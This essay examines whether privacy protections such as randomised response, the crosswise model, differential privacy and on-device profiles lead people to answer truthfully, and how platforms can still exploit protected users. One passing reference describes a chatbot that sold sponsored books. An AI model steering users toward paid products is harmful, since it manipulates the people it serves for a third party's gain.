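Some people don't follow randomised response instructions because they fear that an innocent answer will look like an admission. If Ben dislikes the gambling documentary but the coins tell him to say yes, he may say no anyway. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports evidence of this fear from nine experiments. Randomised response often produced lower estimates than direct questions, and some estimates were below zero. The problem disappeared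 when the behaviour was something to be proud of, or when the researchers described it that way.

The estimate can be badly wrong if a few people refuse to answer as the coin flips require. Of the 800 people who are not fans of the documentary, about 200 get coin flips that require them to say yes. If half of those 200 say no instead, the total falls from 350 yeses to 250, and the service estimates that nobody likes the film, even though every fan has followed the instructions. If more people refuse, the estimate becomes negative.

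Confused people who tick boxes at random pull a crosswise-model estimate towards 50%, which looks like greater honesty when the true figure is low. Walzenbach and Hinz (2023), in *Puzzling Answers to Crosswise Questions*, avoided this problem by asking about blood donation, among other things. Donating blood is rare but admirable, so greater honesty should lower the estimate while random ticking should raise it. In five experiments on residents of a German town, they found no verifiable gain in honesty, and people did no better after practice. *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (2023) finds that the method's estimates differ less from those of direct questioning in general populations than among highly educated people, such as students.

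Researchers can try to correct for people who don't follow the randomized response instructions. *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response* (Sayed, Cruyff and van der Heijden, 2024) discusses one model in which two groups have different odds of having to answer truthfully. Comparing the groups helps to separate people who lack the trait from people who say no regardless of the coin flip.

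A phone that randomises answers automatically would avoid much of this trouble, because Ben would never have to say yes to something untrue. But he would have to trust software whose random choices he can't see. If he didn't, he could give the phone a false answer, to which the service would then add noise.

### Telling people that their data are protected

Cummings and colleagues tested whether hearing about differential privacy makes people more willing to share. In two surveys, a total of 2,424 people imagined that a friend had asked for their salary for a pay-transparency project, or that a doctor had asked them to share their medical records with researchers. People were more willing to share if they learned that particular leaks could not happen. But those who read one of six typical descriptions of differential privacy were no more willing than people who read nothing about privacy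 protection.

Each description made some kinds of leak seem less likely, but often not the kind a given reader cared about. Some also gave readers false hopes, because they didn't make clear whether the organisation would hold the true data.

Earlier experiments by Xiong and colleagues, which Cummings and colleagues review, found that a promise of differential privacy increased willingness to share, especially for sensitive details such as income and drug use. Xiong's team showed the description of differential privacy again to people who misunderstood it and excluded those who still didn't understand. The two results are compatible if the promise mainly affects people who understand it, but few users of a real app would take a comprehension test first.

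Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024), in *Models Matter*, asked 698 people whether they would share their medical history with a research charity. Some read about the central model, under which hackers, employees or the police could still see the true records. Others read about the local model, which protects against all three. The odds of sharing were 1.46 times as high under the local model. If half would share under the central model, about 59% would under the local one.

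Different explanations of the protection had no clear effect on sharing, but a label listing who could see the data, combined with a short account of how the method works, increased trust. This was a better result than in Knijnenburg and Kobsa's app experiment, where some messages backfired. The results suggest that platforms would gain more from offering stronger protection than from describing weak protection better.

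These experiments measured whether people said they would share, not whether they would tell the truth. A platform could test honesty by asking all its users about the gambling documentary. For half of them, chosen at random, the phone would randomise the answer, and the platform would explain beforehand how this works. If the estimated proportion of fans, corrected for the randomisation, were higher in this half, that would suggest that fewer fans were lying.

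### Why protection may not make honesty worthwhile

In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), McSherry and Talwar give another reason to expect honesty. If one person's data can barely change what a system does, that person can gain very little by lying.

Suppose a platform uses everyone's answers to set a single subscription price, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. If Ben answers honestly, he has a 50% chance of a low price that saves him $20. A lie can multiply that chance by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, which would raise it to about 55.3%. Lying therefore raises his expected savings by at most about $1.05, which may not be worth the trouble.

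Differential privacy also limits what Ben can gain from an honest answer. It makes him nearly indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so even a slight reason to lie could lead him to do it. The guarantee can't apply in full to his own recommendations, because they would be useless if his answers barely affected them. If he hides his interest in poker to keep his film list varied, he still has the same reason to hide it.

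*Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?* (Xiao, 2013) shows that differential privacy may be too weak to make people report truthfully if they value privacy for its own sake. Xiao's model counts any information leaked by an honest answer, however little, as a loss to the person answering. That person could avoid the leak entirely by giving the same answer whatever they really think.

Stronger privacy protection doesn't necessarily make people answer truthfully, because it reduces the benefit of honesty as well as the cost. Suppose that telling the truth gains Ben $1 through a better decision by the platform but costs him $1.20 in lost privacy. If halving ε, which strengthens the protection, halves both amounts, he gains 50 cents and loses 60, so he still lies. If the privacy cost falls to 30 cents instead, he tells the truth. Whether stronger protection works therefore depends on how people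 value small losses of privacy, which can't be determined mathematically. Paying Ben to answer wouldn't help, because the platform would pay him the same amount if he lied.

### Keeping the profile with the user

A platform could also avoid collecting profiles. Friedman and colleagues describe designs that spread user data out so that there is no central store to attack. Ben's phone could, for example, keep his ratings, download a list of films and rank them itself. He could then rate films truthfully without revealing his ratings to the platform. But Ana's recommendations would no longer benefit from his ratings unless his phone also sent some of them, perhaps with noise added.

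Recent proposals give this job to a language model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, suggest that an assistant could hold a profile that the user can read and correct, and use it to deal with many services. The user could ask it to avoid anything emotionally intense this week, or to find a quiet hotel near a venue. They argue for the idea but have not tested it, and they acknowledge new risks. An assistant that sees someone's shopping, travel and health data could infer more than any single platform can. It may also recommend only one or two options, so sellers would have good reason to pay to be included.

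*AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) builds and tests a more limited agent that needs no help from the platform. When a user opens a film's page, the agent reads the list of related films there. It then opens the pages of up to eight promising films, collects their lists too, and picks ten films that meet the user's request. In tests on public datasets with a simulated platform, the agent produced an even mix of older and newer films 68% of the time, while the platform's own lists never did. For an even mix of cheap and expensive household products, it succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 16% for the platform's lists.

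Such an agent could remove one reason for misreporting. In the earlier example, Ana ignored comedies she enjoyed so that the platform would show her more horror. With an agent, she could watch what she liked and ask for more horror. Sato did not test whether people would behave more naturally.

The agent could also create false data. If it opens eight pages through Ana's account, the platform may record an interest in eight films she has never looked at. Sato suggests that the agent instead use lists saved during ordinary browsing. The purpose is to save time and reduce the load on the service, but this would also keep the false visits out of Ana's record.

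Ana's privacy then depends on who runs the language model. Sato's agent sends the model item names and the user's request, so if the model runs on another company's servers, that company learns what Ana wanted to keep from the platform. The platform still sees what she watches and buys.

### Protected data can still help a platform manipulate people

A platform could exploit Ben even if his profile never left his phone. Suppose its software runs on the phone, chooses his advertisements there, and offers him free credit just after he loses a bet. He loses as much money as he would if a hacker, employee or advertiser had seen his data, even though none of them has.

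Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it limits what a system reveals about one person, not what it learns about people in general. A platform can still discover from well-protected statistics that people who have just lost a bet respond to free credit. Like the chatbot that sold sponsored books, it can then use that pattern without a stored profile of Ben.

| Measure | What the platform learns about Ben | Can it still exploit him? |
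|---|---|---|
| Noise added to published statistics | His true answers | Yes |
| Noise added on his phone | Randomised answers | Yes, using general patterns and what he is doing now |
| Profile kept on his phone | What he watches and buys | Yes, if its software chooses his advertisements |
| Agent that works for him | What he and the agent open and buy | Less easily, but the agent's owner might |
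| Enforced ban on exploitative advertising | His true answers | Not legally |

The ban does nothing for people who simply dislike being known, so they may go on lying. Adding noise to the data on the phone may reassure them, but it doesn't remove the gambling offer. It could even make such offers more effective. If people who feel protected answer more honestly, the platform gets more accurate statistics about which weaknesses go together, which it can use to target everyone.
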